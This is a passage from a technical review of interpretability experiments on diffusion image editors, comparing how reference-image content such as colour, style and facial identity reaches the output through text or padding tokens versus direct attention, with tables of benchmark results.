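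They suggest that content moves from the prompt to the image tokens in the first block and from the image tokens to the template tokens in the second. Image tokens in later blocks then read it from the template tokens. Attention from the image to the template is close to zero in the first block, reaches half its later level around block 11 and peaks around block 20. This would fit the model writing content to the template tokens early and reading it later.

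The masking result could also have another explanation. Image tokens attend so heavily to the template that abnormal template activations could damage the picture even if they normally store nothing about the apple. A further experiment by Li, Li and colleagues does not rule this out. When they copied the queries, keys and values of only the template tokens from the banana run, the apple was soon disrupted, but no banana appeared. When they copied those of the prompt tokens, the apple barely changed until nearly all the blocks had been replaced, and again no banana appeared. They conclude that the prompt tokens and especially the image tokens carry part of the object's content. The template tokens may be necessary for drawing the object, but they are not enough to specify it.

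### What head pruning adds

Li, Li and colleagues also removed 288 of the 1,440 heads during the last 80% of denoising steps. They measured the effect with GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts that tests for objects, counts, colours and positions. The intact model scored 76.1.

| Heads removed | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| Those attending most to the prompt | 75.5 |
| Those attending most to the template tokens | 69.6 |
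| Random selection | 51.3 |

The first row supports the claim that the model hardly needs to attend to the prompt after the early steps. The second suggests that attention to the template tokens matters more. But removing random heads did far more damage than either, so heads that attend strongly to the template are less important than the average head. The random selection probably included many of what Li, Li and colleagues call rendering heads, which pass information between image tokens. Silencing even a small fraction of rendering heads broke the picture into unrelated patches.

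The pruning also began only after the first 20% of the steps, during which the model determines what object to draw. It therefore tests how the model maintains and refines the object, and provides little evidence about how the content first reaches the template tokens.

### How the two findings fit together

In both models, tokens that start with little or no content take up information about the picture, and disturbing them changes what the model draws. In FLUX.2, the padding tokens take up the colour or style of a reference that the instruction doesn't describe. In Qwen-Image, however, the information starts in the prompt and reaches the template tokens through the unfinished picture, so this result alone doesn't imply that an editor uses text tokens to carry a reference.

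The evidence for FLUX.2 is also stronger in that copying the padding transferred a specific colour in 85.0% of tests, while copying Qwen-Image's template tokens removed the apple without adding the banana. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether the models or the methods caused this difference.

The tokens counted as "padding" in FLUX.2 may also include template tokens. The text encoder of klein 9B adds both kinds, but Ge and colleagues divide the text only into content and padding. Li, Li and colleagues divided the text in the larger FLUX.2 [dev] into prompt and template tokens, and reported no separate figure for padding. The template tokens received 92% of the image-to-text attention, which was spread over much of the template's fixed message, although the most attended token was often the word "that".

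Reference content in klein 9B could therefore be spread over hundreds of padding tokens or, if the padding group included template tokens, concentrated in a few of those. Repeating the copying experiment with three groups, so that template tokens are separate from padding, would show which.

Li, Li and colleagues examined one editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, but only its attention weights. Each template token received 194 times as much attention as a reference token from the image autoencoder. However, 4,096 such reference tokens would together receive about four times as much attention as the five template tokens combined.

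### Whether attention sinks matter

The template tokens of Qwen-Image are attention sinks, and experiments on sinks in other models might cast doubt on whether these tokens store anything useful. Wu and Summa, for example, blocked the strongest sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 without reducing agreement with the prompt, but they did not determine how many of these sinks were padding and how many were content.

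Blocking the top tokens changed the pictures. When Wu and Summa blocked the top 10 or 50, a model of human preferences gave the pictures lower scores than those made with the same number of random tokens blocked. This difference grew with the number of tokens blocked. Agreement with the prompt remained stable throughout.

The effect of removing sinks differs widely between architectures. Li, Yang and colleagues removed three frequent sinks from FLUX.1-dev, including the token in the last text position, which must be padding when the prompt is short. The GenEval score fell from 67.14 to 64.81, while the score on a benchmark with longer prompts rose from 83.67 to 84.19. In Infinity-2B, which builds a picture from coarse to fine and has a single dominant sink, removing that token lowered GenEval from 64.56 to 11.37.

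Neither study rules out that an editor stores reference content in its padding tokens. If one padding token is missing, hundreds of others may still hold the same content. Agreement with the prompt also doesn't measure whether the output keeps the reference content, because a car of any colour fits the prompt "draw a car in this color". A useful test would block the output's attention to the most attended padding tokens in FLUX.2, check whether the car keeps the reference's colour, and compare the result with blocking random padding tokens.

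Whether a token is a sink depends on how much attention it receives, and whether it is a register depends on what it stores, so a token can be either, both or neither.

### Registers that developers add on purpose

Starodubcev and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour among the learnable registers they added to diffusion transformers, which were trained from scratch to generate 256 × 256 images directly as pixels. They tested how well a simple classifier could tell from each register what the image showed. Accuracy was about 90% for some registers but only about 2% for others, which also had unusually large activations and so seemed to serve as sinks.

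After 200 epochs of training, the smallest model had an FID of 5.30 with registers and 7.39 without. FID measures how far generated pictures are from real ones, so lower is better. The benefit was smaller for a model that, like FLUX.2, works on the latents of a variational autoencoder, where FID was 9.40 with registers and 10.40 without. Registers made the results worse with another kind of latent.

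Li, Yang and colleagues added a single trained register to FLUX.1-dev and left the rest of the model unchanged. The GenEval score rose from 67.14 to 68.85, but the register became the strongest sink in only 0.53% of the cases they examined, and the existing sinks remained nearly as dominant as before. FLUX.1-dev already has hundreds of padding tokens, which may be why one more register changed so little.

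### Whether padding length limits what the text can carry

Ge and colleagues conclude that the length of the padding determines how much reference content the text tokens can hold. They did not vary the length, so this is a hypothesis. If correct, it would matter to developers who want to shorten the text sequence to reduce computation.

The closest evidence in its favour comes from Starodubcev and colleagues, who trained one model with different numbers of registers. After 120 epochs, FID fell from 11.1 without registers to 8.37 with 4, 6.80 with 16 and 6.45 with 32, so more registers helped, but with diminishing returns. However, these models had no reference image, and FID measures overall quality, not the amount of stored content.

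Other results suggest that simple properties need very little space. In FLUX.1-schnell, the full padding gave higher similarity than clean padding. The first fifth alone gave nearly half of that improvement, and the second fifth alone gave about a third. The parts probably hold overlapping content, although CLIP scores don't add up exactly. A text token in klein 9B has 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers and a plain colour needs only three, so storing yellow surely doesn't require five hundred padding tokens.

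If the text tokens hold only what a prompt could express, longer padding would not help with a stranger's face either. It might help with a reference that has many describable parts, such as a room with eight pieces of furniture, each a different colour.

A test would run the same edits with, say, 0, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 500 padding tokens. It should block reference→output, so that the direct route can't make up for anything the text fails to carry. It also has to separate storage from attention. Suppose that each of n padding tokens contributes 1 to the denominator of the softmax for an output token, and all other tokens together contribute 4,500. The padding's attention mass is then

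n / (n + 4,500)

which is 10% for 500 padding tokens but only 2.2% for 100. The shorter padding would have less influence on the picture even if it stored exactly the same content. To correct for this, the experimenter can add log(500/n) to the attention score of every padding token. For n = 100 this is about 1.61, which multiplies each token's contribution by five and restores the 10%. If the colour returns after this correction, the shorter padding had enough storage and only lacked attention.

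The references should range from one colour to eight colours on eight different objects. If capacity is the limit, eight colours should need more padding than one. If both fail at the same length, something else is probably responsible, such as a lack of training on short sequences. Generating images without a reference at each length would show how much shortening the padding harms generation in general. Some harm is likely, because Toker, Galil and colleagues found that FLUX often missed details when they removed the padding.

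A longer instruction shortens the padding without changing the total sequence length. In a 512-token sequence, a 400-token instruction leaves at most 112 tokens for padding. An experimenter could add irrelevant sentences to "draw a car in this color" and check whether the car matches the reference colour less closely, though the extra words might interfere with the edit or store the colour information themselves. The most convincing test would be to train otherwise identical editors with different padding lengths, because a model that has always had 500 padding tokens may never have learned to work with five.

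## Changing how much the output attends to the reference

The experiments on padding tokens concern the text route. Much of the evidence on the direct route, reference→output, comes from researchers with practical aims, such as protecting photographs from editing or making an editor reproduce a face more faithfully. Their methods change how much the output tokens attend to the reference. Some of their papers also include controlled tests that change only this attention, and these tests are more informative here than the finished methods.

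### Cutting attention to the reference in FLUX.1 Kontext

Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, wanted to make invisible changes to a photograph that would stop an image-editing model from putting the person into new pictures. They first tried a standard attack on FLUX.1 Kontext, adjusting the photograph's pixels to make the model's predictions as wrong as possible. The edits came out slightly blurred and oddly lit, but the face was still clear.

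Shen and colleagues then removed all attention from output tokens to reference tokens while Kontext ran. In the one example they show, the picture followed the prompt but no longer resembled the photograph. They conclude that the cut disconnects the output from the reference, but they report no success rate and don't specify which blocks and denoising steps the cut covered. Ge and colleagues made the same kind of cut in FLUX.2.

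To find out when the reference matters most, they used a copy of the reference as the target image, added noise to it, and calculated how sensitive the model's error was to each group of image tokens. The error was more sensitive to the reference tokens at high noise levels, which come early in denoising, and to the output tokens at low noise levels. This is expected when the correct answer is a copy of the reference and the output is still mostly noise. The calculation counts every path from the reference to the prediction, including those through the text, so it doesn't show which path matters early.

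Shen and colleagues also measured the output's attention mass on the reference in each block and found it highest in the early-to-middle blocks. Their protection method, DeContext, therefore changes the photograph's pixels to lower this mass in single-stream blocks 0 to 25, using only the noisiest steps. They scored the similarity between the face in the photograph and the face in the output with ArcFace, a face-recognition model. For the prompt "a photo of this person", the average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.16 on one set of 50 people and from 0.79 to 0.12 on another.

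### Setting the reference mass to zero or to one

*Copying As Defense* edits Kontext's attention weights directly, setting the total attention an output token gives the reference to either 0 or 1. Setting it to 0 is an ordinary knockout of reference→output. The edit to 1 multiplies all the weights on the reference tokens by the same factor so that they take all the attention. If they summed to 0.3 before, that factor is about 3.3.

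The researchers applied each intervention to increasingly long runs of double-stream blocks, starting from the first. With the attention mass set to 0, Kontext still produced plausible edits that followed the instruction. With the mass set to 1, the output became more like the reference as the run grew longer, until Kontext was copying its input. With a plain black reference, Kontext drew a new picture when the mass was 0 and returned a black one when it was 1.

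PickScore measures how well a picture matches a description of the requested edit. On ten full-body images, the score hardly changed when the mass was 0 and fell substantially when it was 1.

The result for a mass of 0 is weak evidence about what the direct route carries. The intervention covered only the double-stream blocks, so the output could still attend to the reference in the 38 single-stream blocks that follow. PickScore also measures whether the requested change was made, not whether everything else was preserved. If the instruction is to put a woman in a red coat, a picture of a different woman in a red coat could score just as well.

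Setting the mass to 1 is identical to blocking both text→output and output→output, so in those blocks the output tokens receive nothing from the instruction or from one another. Kontext might copy its input because the reference outweighs everything else, or because the instruction arrives too late to change the picture. Blocking text→output alone in the same blocks would help distinguish these explanations. The black reference rules out a third, that the model generates a typical photograph of a person when it loses the instruction.

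The experiment shows that the direct route can carry a whole picture, including its colours, when the output is forced to attend only to the reference. This is consistent with the FLUX.2 finding that colour normally depends on the text tokens, because ordinary edits don't impose that restriction.

### What the protection rates measure

The protection method that *Copying As Defense* builds on this result also changes the photograph's pixels, but it tries to raise the reference mass towards 1 for every output token in the early double-stream blocks. The researchers compared it with DeContext on Kontext and on another editor, FIBO Edit. They used 20 portraits and 30 synthetic full-body photographs, with 15 edits of each. The table gives the share of edits that succeeded, so lower rates mean better protection:

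| Editor and photographs | Unprotected | DeContext | Copying as Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kontext, portraits | 82.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| Kontext, full-body | 81.6% | 24.9% | 5.1% |
| FIBO Edit, portraits | 80.0% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| FIBO Edit, full-body | 81.8% | 66.4% | 56.4% |
| Average | 81.4% | 43.0% | 24.0% |

The average for DeContext combines very different results across the editors. At most about a quarter of edits succeeded on Kontext, the model Shen and colleagues designed it for, while most edits still succeeded on FIBO Edit.

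An edit counted as successful only if it made the requested change, preserved the person's identity and unrelated content, and avoided major artefacts. DeContext and Copying as Defense can therefore lower the success rate for opposite reasons. For portraits in Kontext, DeContext slightly raised the average PickScore, from 21.05 to 21.84, while ArcFace similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.35. The edited images mostly showed the requested change, but the person was no longer recognisable as the original. Copying as Defense lowered PickScore to 18.65, and the requested change often failed to appear.

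Yet ArcFace similarity was also only 0.33 under Copying as Defense, which is surprising if the output is a copy of the photograph. The researchers call the results lossy copies, and much of the face is evidently lost. Changing pixels only roughly reproduces the effect of the direct intervention.

They attribute DeContext's failures partly to "token coverage". In one of their portraits, 944 of the 1,024 reference tokens belong mainly to the person, compared with 322 in a full-body photograph, where only 49 cover the face. DeContext lowers the average attention mass over the whole reference, so with the full-body photograph it could reach a low average by suppressing attention to the background while the output still attends to the face.

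This explanation is sensible, but the success rates provide little support for it. Under DeContext, edits of full-body photographs succeeded more often than edits of portraits by only 3.9 percentage points in Kontext and 6.7 points in FIBO Edit. With 300 portrait edits and 450 full-body edits, the gap in Kontext could easily be due to chance. ArcFace similarity fell by about the same proportion for both kinds of photograph (62% and 64%).

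The rates also cannot show which route the lost content would have taken. Changing a photograph's pixels changes its reference tokens before the first block, which changes the keys and values that text, output and reference tokens all use. A perturbation that lowers the output's attention to the reference may also lower the text's attention to it, or damage the colour and detail in the values. DeContext could therefore disrupt the text route without targeting it.

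### Raising attention to the reference by degrees

Knockouts don't show how the output would respond to a smaller change in attention. *Mind the RefGAP* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides such evidence for increases in attention. Its method, RefGAP, strengthens attention to the reference while an editor runs, without changing the model or the image.

Their main task is head swapping. The user supplies a picture or video to edit and a second image of the person whose head should appear in it. "Reference" here means only the second image. A mask divides the picture or video into a region to edit and a region to keep.

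Wang and colleagues first measured the attention mass on the reference and divided it by the share the reference would receive under uniform attention. This ratio was below 1 for the region to edit in five of six editors. They left out JoyAI-Video-Edit, where the reference's share of the tokens varies during generation. The FLUX.2 klein they tested has 25 blocks, so it is not the 32-block 9B version that Ge and colleagues studied.

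RefGAP then adds an offset b to the score between every output token in the region to edit and every reference token:

b = 0.6 × log(1/ρ)

Here ρ is the average reference mass in that region, which the method remeasures in each block at each step. If ρ is 0.10, the offset is about 1.38, which multiplies each reference token's contribution to the softmax by about 4 and raises the reference mass of a typical output token from 10% to about 31%. If ρ is only 0.01, the offset is about 2.76 and the mass rises to about 14%. For output tokens in the region to keep, RefGAP subtracts an offset instead, so that the stronger reference doesn't affect the background.

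The table shows the results for 1,040 head swaps. Identity is the similarity to the correct person's face according to AdaFace, another face-recognition model. Pose error measures how far facial landmarks are from their correct positions.

| Editor | Mass relative to uniform | Identity, before → after | Pose error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| JoyAI-Video-Edit | not measured | 0.507 → 0.644 | 0.043 → 0.085 |
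| LoomVideo | 0.22 | 0.608 → 0.665 | 0.107 → 0.098 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.35 | 0.726 → 0.790 | 0.097 → 0.153 |
| FLUX.2 klein-base | 0.22 | 0.588 → 0.799 | 0.169 → 0.236 |
| VACE | 1.79 | 0.405 → 0.729 | 0.198 → 0.200 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.30 | 0.609 → 0.723 | 0.179 → 0.179 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.24 | 0.207 → 0.693 | 0.255 → 0.258 |

Identity improved in all seven editors, and did so again in a face-swapping test, by 0.237 on average. This is good evidence that reference→output attention carries facial identity in many editors besides FLUX.2. The offset applies only to queries from the image being generated, so it acts specifically on the direct route, unlike a pixel perturbation.

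The first column again shows that attention mass alone is a poor indicator of how well an editor preserves identity. VACE had by far the highest ratio, but its identity score was the second lowest before the correction, and it gained more from the correction than any other editor except OmniGen2.

Part of the improvement may also come from the region to keep. Before the correction, 57.7% of Qwen-Image-Edit's outputs were near-copies of the reference image, and RefGAP reduced this to 9.1%. Near-copies score highly on identity even though they don't contain the edit. When Wang and colleagues scored them as zero, Qwen-Image-Edit's score rose from 0.153 to 0.645, a much larger gain than before, and the other six editors still improved.

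#### How identity responds to the size of the offset

Wang and colleagues also tested fixed offsets in place of the varying one, on 40 head swaps in four editors. The table shows the identity score for each setting. Every setting except the unmodified editor also includes the correction in the region to keep, so the change from the unmodified editor to the next setting is not due to the offset alone.

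| Editor | Unmodified | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.807 | 0.851 | 0.883 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.888 | 0.888 |
| FLUX.2 klein-base | 0.590 | 0.806 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| LoomVideo | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.717 | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.774 |
| JoyAI-Video-Edit | 0.557 | 0.647 | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.625 | – | – |

In klein, identity levels off once the offset reaches about 1.5. In LoomVideo, where the reference starts with less than 1% of the attention, identity is still rising at 3.0. In JoyAI-Video-Edit, identity peaks and then falls, and in a related test with an offset of 2.5 it dropped to about 0.42, well below the unmodified editor. More attention to the reference therefore helps only up to a point, presumably because the output then gets too little of the information it needs from other tokens.

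Knocking out all attention to the reference measures only the total loss, but the curve for klein suggests that the last part of that attention contributes much less than the first. An editor could probably lose some of its attention to the reference with little harm to identity, and then deteriorate quickly as it loses more. Nobody has published the lower half of this curve.

#### Pose comes along with the face

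In JoyAI-Video-Edit and both versions of klein, RefGAP made the head's pose less accurate. Wang and colleagues suspected that the output was also copying the pose and expression of the person in the reference image. To check, they measured how much closer the output had moved to the reference and subtracted the same measure for an unrelated reference. By this measure, the head turned towards the reference pose by 1.8 degrees in klein and 3.7 degrees in klein-base. In Qwen-Image-Edit, where pose error had not changed, there was no clear movement towards the reference pose.

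The direct route therefore seems to carry exact visual detail whether or not it belongs to the requested property. Applying the same offset to every reference token can't separate the shape of a nose from the angle of the head. The result fits the claim that reference→output carries fine-grained content, and suggests that something else must determine which details the output uses in an ordinary edit. The instruction is an obvious candidate.

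#### Scenes respond less consistently than faces

Wang and colleagues applied the same offsets to background replacement, where the reference shows a place and the person in the picture should stay the same. If the reference scene reached the output mainly through the text, stronger direct attention should have little effect on how well the scene is reproduced. In klein, similarity to the reference scene hardly changed, from 0.629 to 0.630, although identity had clearly improved in the same editor.

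This is weak evidence. The measure, based on features from the image model DINOv2, responds to layout and objects as well as to the kind of place, and Ge and colleagues found that reproducing a particular bathroom depends on the direct route. Results also differed between the other editors, with similarity rising from 0.245 to 0.515 in OmniGen2 but falling from 0.299 to 0.042 in Qwen-Image-Edit. Wang and colleagues could not explain the fall, and limiting the offsets to the second half of the network did not prevent it.

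### Scaling keys and values, and dropping reference tokens

GRAG (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and DCAG (Li, 2026) also adjust editing strength, using coefficients the user chooses to change the vectors that enter attention. Scaling a key and scaling a value have different effects. Multiplying a reference token's key by 1.5 multiplies all its attention scores by 1.5, so a positive score rises, a negative one falls, and every other token's weight changes too. RefGAP instead adds an offset, which raises all the token's scores equally. Multiplying the token's value by 1.5 increases what the token contributes without changing any attention weights.

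Scaling values would therefore be a cleaner way to test the direct route. If an output token has a mass m on the reference, and r and s are the average values it receives from the reference and from everything else, a factor c gives

cmr + (1 − m)s

Lowering c from 1 to 0 would gradually remove the reference's contribution without shifting attention to the text and output tokens. To leave the text route intact, the experimenter would have to apply c only to what the output tokens receive from the reference. But GRAG and DCAG are tools for controlling edits, and neither isolates the direct route this way.

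A simpler intervention is to remove reference tokens. In *Keep The Essentials*, Parihar, Raina and colleagues (2026) randomly dropped 80% of the reference tokens in FLUX.2 klein without retraining it. In their example, the output kept the overall layout but lost most of the fine detail. At 512 × 512 pixels, this leaves about 205 of 1,024 tokens, spread across the picture, each with its original position code. That is enough to indicate where the large objects are, but a face that covers 49 tokens would be left with about ten.

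The pattern matches the distinction between global and fine-grained properties, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of properties take different routes, because dropping a token removes it for the text tokens as well as for the output. Some of the detail may also be lost because the input is unfamiliar, not because information is missing, since klein was trained only on complete images. Parihar and colleagues found that light retraining with 5% to 25% of the tokens considerably improved structure and identity. Choosing tokens from the main subject further helped preserve identity.

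Reference tokens also differ in how much they affect the output. *Token Pruning for In-Context Generation in Diffusion Transformers* introduces ToPi, which drops the reference tokens with the least influence. It scores each token by multiplying the attention it receives from output tokens by the length of its value vector. In a test on Kontext that removed half the reference tokens, this score preserved the original output slightly better than attention alone. For local edits, for example, PSNR, a measure of pixel-level similarity, was 27.52 with ToPi's score and 27.03 with attention alone. Attention is therefore a fairly good guide to which reference tokens matter, even though the total attention on the reference is a poor guide to what information passes through it to the output.

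ToPi leaves the first ten blocks untouched, so every reference token can pass on its content before any are removed. Its good results therefore don't show that half of the reference is unnecessary from the start.

### Why FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 appear to disagree

According to Shen and colleagues, when the output in Kontext cannot attend to the reference, only the text prompt controls it. In FLUX.2, most edits still kept the colour or style of the reference under the same restriction. If both descriptions are right, the text tokens carry reference content in FLUX.2 but not in Kontext.

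The disagreement may come mostly from what the researchers looked for. Shen and colleagues looked at whether a person stayed recognisable, and the same cut usually destroyed identity in FLUX.2 as well. The two results conflict only if Kontext also lost global properties, such as the person's apparent age, the colours of the photograph or the kind of place it showed. A single picture of a different person can't show whether it did, because the new picture might share the original's hair colour either because the text tokens carried it or because that colour is common.

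DeContext's results are some evidence that global properties disappear too. For portraits, a general CLIP-based measure of image similarity fell from about 0.95 to 0.50. But these results come from altered photographs, where the text tokens also received a distorted reference, so they can't show what would remain if only the output's direct attention to the reference were blocked.

The models themselves may also differ. Kontext has more blocks than FLUX.2 klein 9B and a different text encoder, so it may have learned to rely less on its text tokens. Those tokens almost certainly have room for extra content, because padding tokens in the related model FLUX.1-schnell take up content from the prompt during generation. It is unknown whether Kontext's padding takes up content from a reference image, because none of these studies measured or blocked reference→text in Kontext.

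Differences in which blocks were cut can't easily explain the disagreement. Ge and colleagues cut reference→output attention in every block, and the colour survived. If Shen and colleagues cut it in only some blocks, the reference had more ways to reach the output, which makes a complete loss harder to explain. Incomplete coverage does help to explain why Kontext could still edit after the early-block cuts in *Copying As Defense*.

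The most important difference is sample size, since the FLUX.2 rates come from hundreds of edits and the Kontext claim comes from one published example. The FLUX.2 result is therefore much better supported for colour and cartoon style. The Kontext example doesn't cast doubt on that result, but it does mean we shouldn't assume the result also holds for Kontext. Running the same colour and style edits in Kontext, with each route blocked in turn, would test whether it does.

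### Early and late blocks

The studies also seem to disagree about where in the network the direct route matters. Shen and colleagues emphasise early-to-middle blocks, *Copying As Defense* uses only early ones, and Wang and colleagues often correct only the second half. Some of this disagreement disappears when the blocks are placed on a common scale. Shen and colleagues compared three versions of DeContext, each of which lowered the reference mass in a different part of Kontext:

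| Blocks used to design the perturbation | Position in the whole network | Identity similarity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 double-stream blocks | 0–33% | 0.52 |
| Single-stream blocks 0–25 | 33–79% | 0.13 |
| Single-stream blocks 12–37 | 54–100% | 0.20 |

The blocks they call early-to-middle single-stream blocks are mostly in the middle of the network. The version aimed at the later blocks worked almost as well, and the two versions share 14 blocks, so this comparison is weak evidence that early single-stream blocks matter more than late ones. The weak effect of targeting double-stream blocks is better supported, because a similar test in *Copying As Defense* agrees with it. In that test, a perturbation designed to lower the reference mass in early double-stream blocks reduced edit success on full-body photographs only from 81.6% to 80.7%. Yang and colleagues also found that attention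 in Kontext's double-stream blocks stays largely within each group of tokens.

These perturbations still don't isolate a set of blocks, because they alter the photograph before it enters the network. Shen and colleagues found that an attack designed for some blocks lowered the reference mass in all of them.

RefGAP changes only chosen blocks. In four editors, correcting only the second half of the network produced between 66% and 91% of the identity gain from correcting every block, with the highest share in klein. Late blocks can therefore transfer facial detail. But Wang and colleagues did not correct the first half alone, which might have produced a similar gain.

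In the copying experiment, forcing all attention onto the reference in a few early blocks can determine the whole picture, because every later block builds on the result. This doesn't show that those blocks supply most of the reference content in an ordinary edit. Blocks with a high attention mass on the reference don't necessarily supply most of it either. In ToPi's measurements of Kontext, the reference mass was highest in blocks 13, 18 and 31, counting from 0. Blocks 13 and 18 are double-stream blocks, the type in which lowering the mass had the least effect.

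### Early and late denoising steps

Evidence about denoising steps is more consistent. ToPi found that the output's attention to the reference declined as denoising proceeded, in both Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit. Averaged over all blocks, this attention stayed below 30% throughout. It fell faster in edits that changed the style than in edits that resized something. The faster fall isn't evidence about how a reference's style reaches the output, because in these edits the new style came from the instruction and the model had to abandon the reference's style.

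Wang and colleagues switched RefGAP off at the start of denoising and left the editor otherwise unchanged. In klein, which takes four steps, turning RefGAP off for the first step removed 93% of the pose error it had added, but also 58% of the identity gain. In JoyAI-Video-Edit, which takes two steps, the same change removed 79% of the added pose error and only 23% of the identity gain. The first step strongly influences how the head is turned, while later steps can still add much of what makes the face recognisable.

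This refines Shen and colleagues' emphasis on early steps. The early steps set the overall layout, which may be why disrupting the reference then does so much damage, but the output keeps taking facial detail from the reference afterwards. None of these experiments tested whether colour or drawing style follows the same schedule. One could test this in FLUX.2 by blocking reference→output at one denoising step at a time and scoring colour, style and identity separately, then repeating the test with reference→text.

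## Editors that encode the reference twice

The text encoder in the FLUX.2 experiments never receives the reference image. Qwen-Image-Edit and Step1X-Edit encode the reference twice, once with the instruction and once by itself. Ge and colleagues see this design as a precedent for the split they found in FLUX.2, but they think their routing question is meaningless for Qwen-Image-Edit.

### How the reference enters

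A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Qwen-Image-Edit uses one, Qwen2.5-VL, as its text encoder. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the vision-language model captures the meaning of the scene and a VAE preserves its visual detail. An edit runs as follows:

1. The software puts the reference image and the instruction into a chat template, with a system prompt written for image inputs.
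2. The vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL turns the image into vectors, which join the words in one sequence.
3. The language model processes this sequence in 28 layers. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the instruction comes after the image, so the words can take up image content.
4. The hidden states of the last layer become the text tokens of the diffusion transformer.
5. The VAE separately compresses the same image into latents, which become the reference tokens.
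6. The diffusion transformer applies joint attention to the text, reference and output tokens in 60 double-stream blocks.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *DiE-VL* that Step1X-Edit has the same two encodings. Step1X-Edit also uses Qwen2.5-VL, but a separate connector module converts Qwen2.5-VL's hidden states into the form the diffusion model needs.

Given the yellow square and the prompt "draw a chair in this color", the token for "color" can therefore contain yellow before the first diffusion block. The text tokens also include the hidden states at the image's positions. *Hierarchical Concept-to-Appearance Guidance for Multi-Subject Image Generation* (Xu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) accordingly counts four groups of tokens in an editor of this type, so each block has sixteen possible flows instead of nine.

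### Why blocking reference→text is no longer enough

Leaving aside detours through the output, yellow can now reach the chair by three routes. It can pass directly from the VAE's reference tokens to the output, pass from those tokens through the text, or enter the text from the vision-language model. Each intervention closes a different set:

| Intervention | VAE→output | VAE→text→output | Vision-language model→text→output |
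|---|---|---|---|
| Block reference→text | Open | Closed | Open |
| Block reference→output | Closed | Open | Open |
| Remove the VAE's reference tokens | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Give the vision-language model a blank image | Open | Open | Closed |
| Give it a blank image and block reference→text | Open | Closed | Closed |

In FLUX.2, blocking reference→text made the colour disappear in most edits. If the same block left the chair yellow in Qwen-Image-Edit, the text tokens might still be supplying the yellow, because they had it from the start. Similarly, a yellow picture from the text-to-image lens would not show that the text tokens had taken up anything inside the diffusion model, unless the experimenter compared it with one decoded from the tokens before the first block.

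Ge and colleagues are therefore right that their experiments would not answer the original question here. But the last two rows of the table suggest a way to adapt them. If the vision-language model receives a blank image, the text tokens start without information from the reference, as in FLUX.2, so blocking reference→text becomes informative again. A blank image has content of its own, though, so "this color" might now mean white. The editor also would not have been trained with different images in its two encoders.

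### Giving each encoder a different image

One can also ask which encoder supplies which property. This is easier to test in one respect, because the experimenter can change an input without intervening on attention. The direct test is to give image A to the vision-language model and image B to the VAE, with the same instruction and noise, and check which image the output resembles.

For colour, A could be a green square and B a yellow one. Let s(V, E) be the position of the output's colour between yellow (0) and green (1), where V is the image given to the vision-language model and E the image given to the VAE. Running all four combinations gives the average effect of each encoder:

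vision-language effect = ½[s(A, A) − s(B, A) + s(A, B) − s(B, B)]

VAE effect = ½[s(A, A) − s(A, B) + s(B, A) − s(B, B)]

Suppose the car is fully green (s = 1) when both encoders receive the green reference and fully yellow (s = 0) when both receive the yellow one. If s is 0.8 when only the vision-language model receives green and 0.1 when only the VAE does, the effect is 0.85 for the vision-language model and 0.15 for the VAE. The colour then comes mainly from the vision-language model. The same design works for style, using a drawing and a photograph of similar subjects, and for identity, using two portraits and a face-recognition score.

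If Qwen-Image-Edit divides the work as FLUX.2 seems to, colour and style should come from the vision-language model and identity from the VAE. The test would not show which route the information takes inside the diffusion model, since colour from the VAE could pass through the text tokens. Repeating the test with reference→text blocked would help separate the routes.

Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VibeEdit*, came close to this test. They adapted Qwen-Image-Edit so that users can draw their instructions on the picture, for example by circling a chair and writing a new colour beside it. The vision-language model always received the picture with these marks, while the VAE's input varied:

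| VAE input | Rubric score | PSNR outside the edited region |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 24.7 | 21.3 dB |
| Picture with marks | 58.6 | 24.2 dB |
| Clean picture and marks as two separate images | 67.8 | 27.0 dB |

The rubric score is the percentage of yes/no checks that an edit passes. The checks cover whether the edit made the change, preserved everything else and looks good. The benchmark has 419 edits.

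In the first row, the vision-language model receives the marked picture and the VAE receives an unmarked copy, and the editor usually fails. This is surprising because a vision-language model should be good at reading a note that says "red". Perhaps its last layer conveys the note but not exactly which chair the circle surrounds. Even the clean parts of the picture changed more in this row, despite the VAE's unmarked copy, so the editor was not simply ignoring the marks and returning its input.

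The three rows probably come from separately trained versions of the editor. If they came from a single trained model, the low score in the first row would partly reflect an input that the model was never trained on. In either case, the marks are instructions about what to change, so we can't infer from the scores which encoder supplies a reference's colour or style.

### Removing the VAE from a trained editor

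Intervening on a trained editor shows what it relies on, whereas an ablation that retrains the editor without a component shows what it can learn to do without that component, possibly by finding a substitute that the original never used. Xu and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment.

They extended Qwen-Image-Edit to combine several people and a background from different references. In one version, training omitted the VAE's reference tokens half the time, so the editor had to learn to use the vision-language model's description of the images. They call this VAE dropout. They then removed the VAE's reference tokens at inference from models trained with and without it. GPT-4.1 scored the results from 0 to 10 on a test set of 300 examples:

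| Training | Subject consistency without VAE tokens | Subject consistency with VAE tokens | Prompt following without VAE tokens | Prompt following with VAE tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.81 | 7.65–7.85 | 6.59 | 6.80–7.06 |
| With VAE dropout | 7.35 | 7.71–7.91 | 7.26 | 7.18–7.31 |

The ranges cover versions with and without a further change to attention, described below. Removing the VAE tokens from the ordinary model lowered subject consistency by about two points and prompt following by at most half a point. This is good evidence that the ordinary model needs the VAE to reproduce its subjects.

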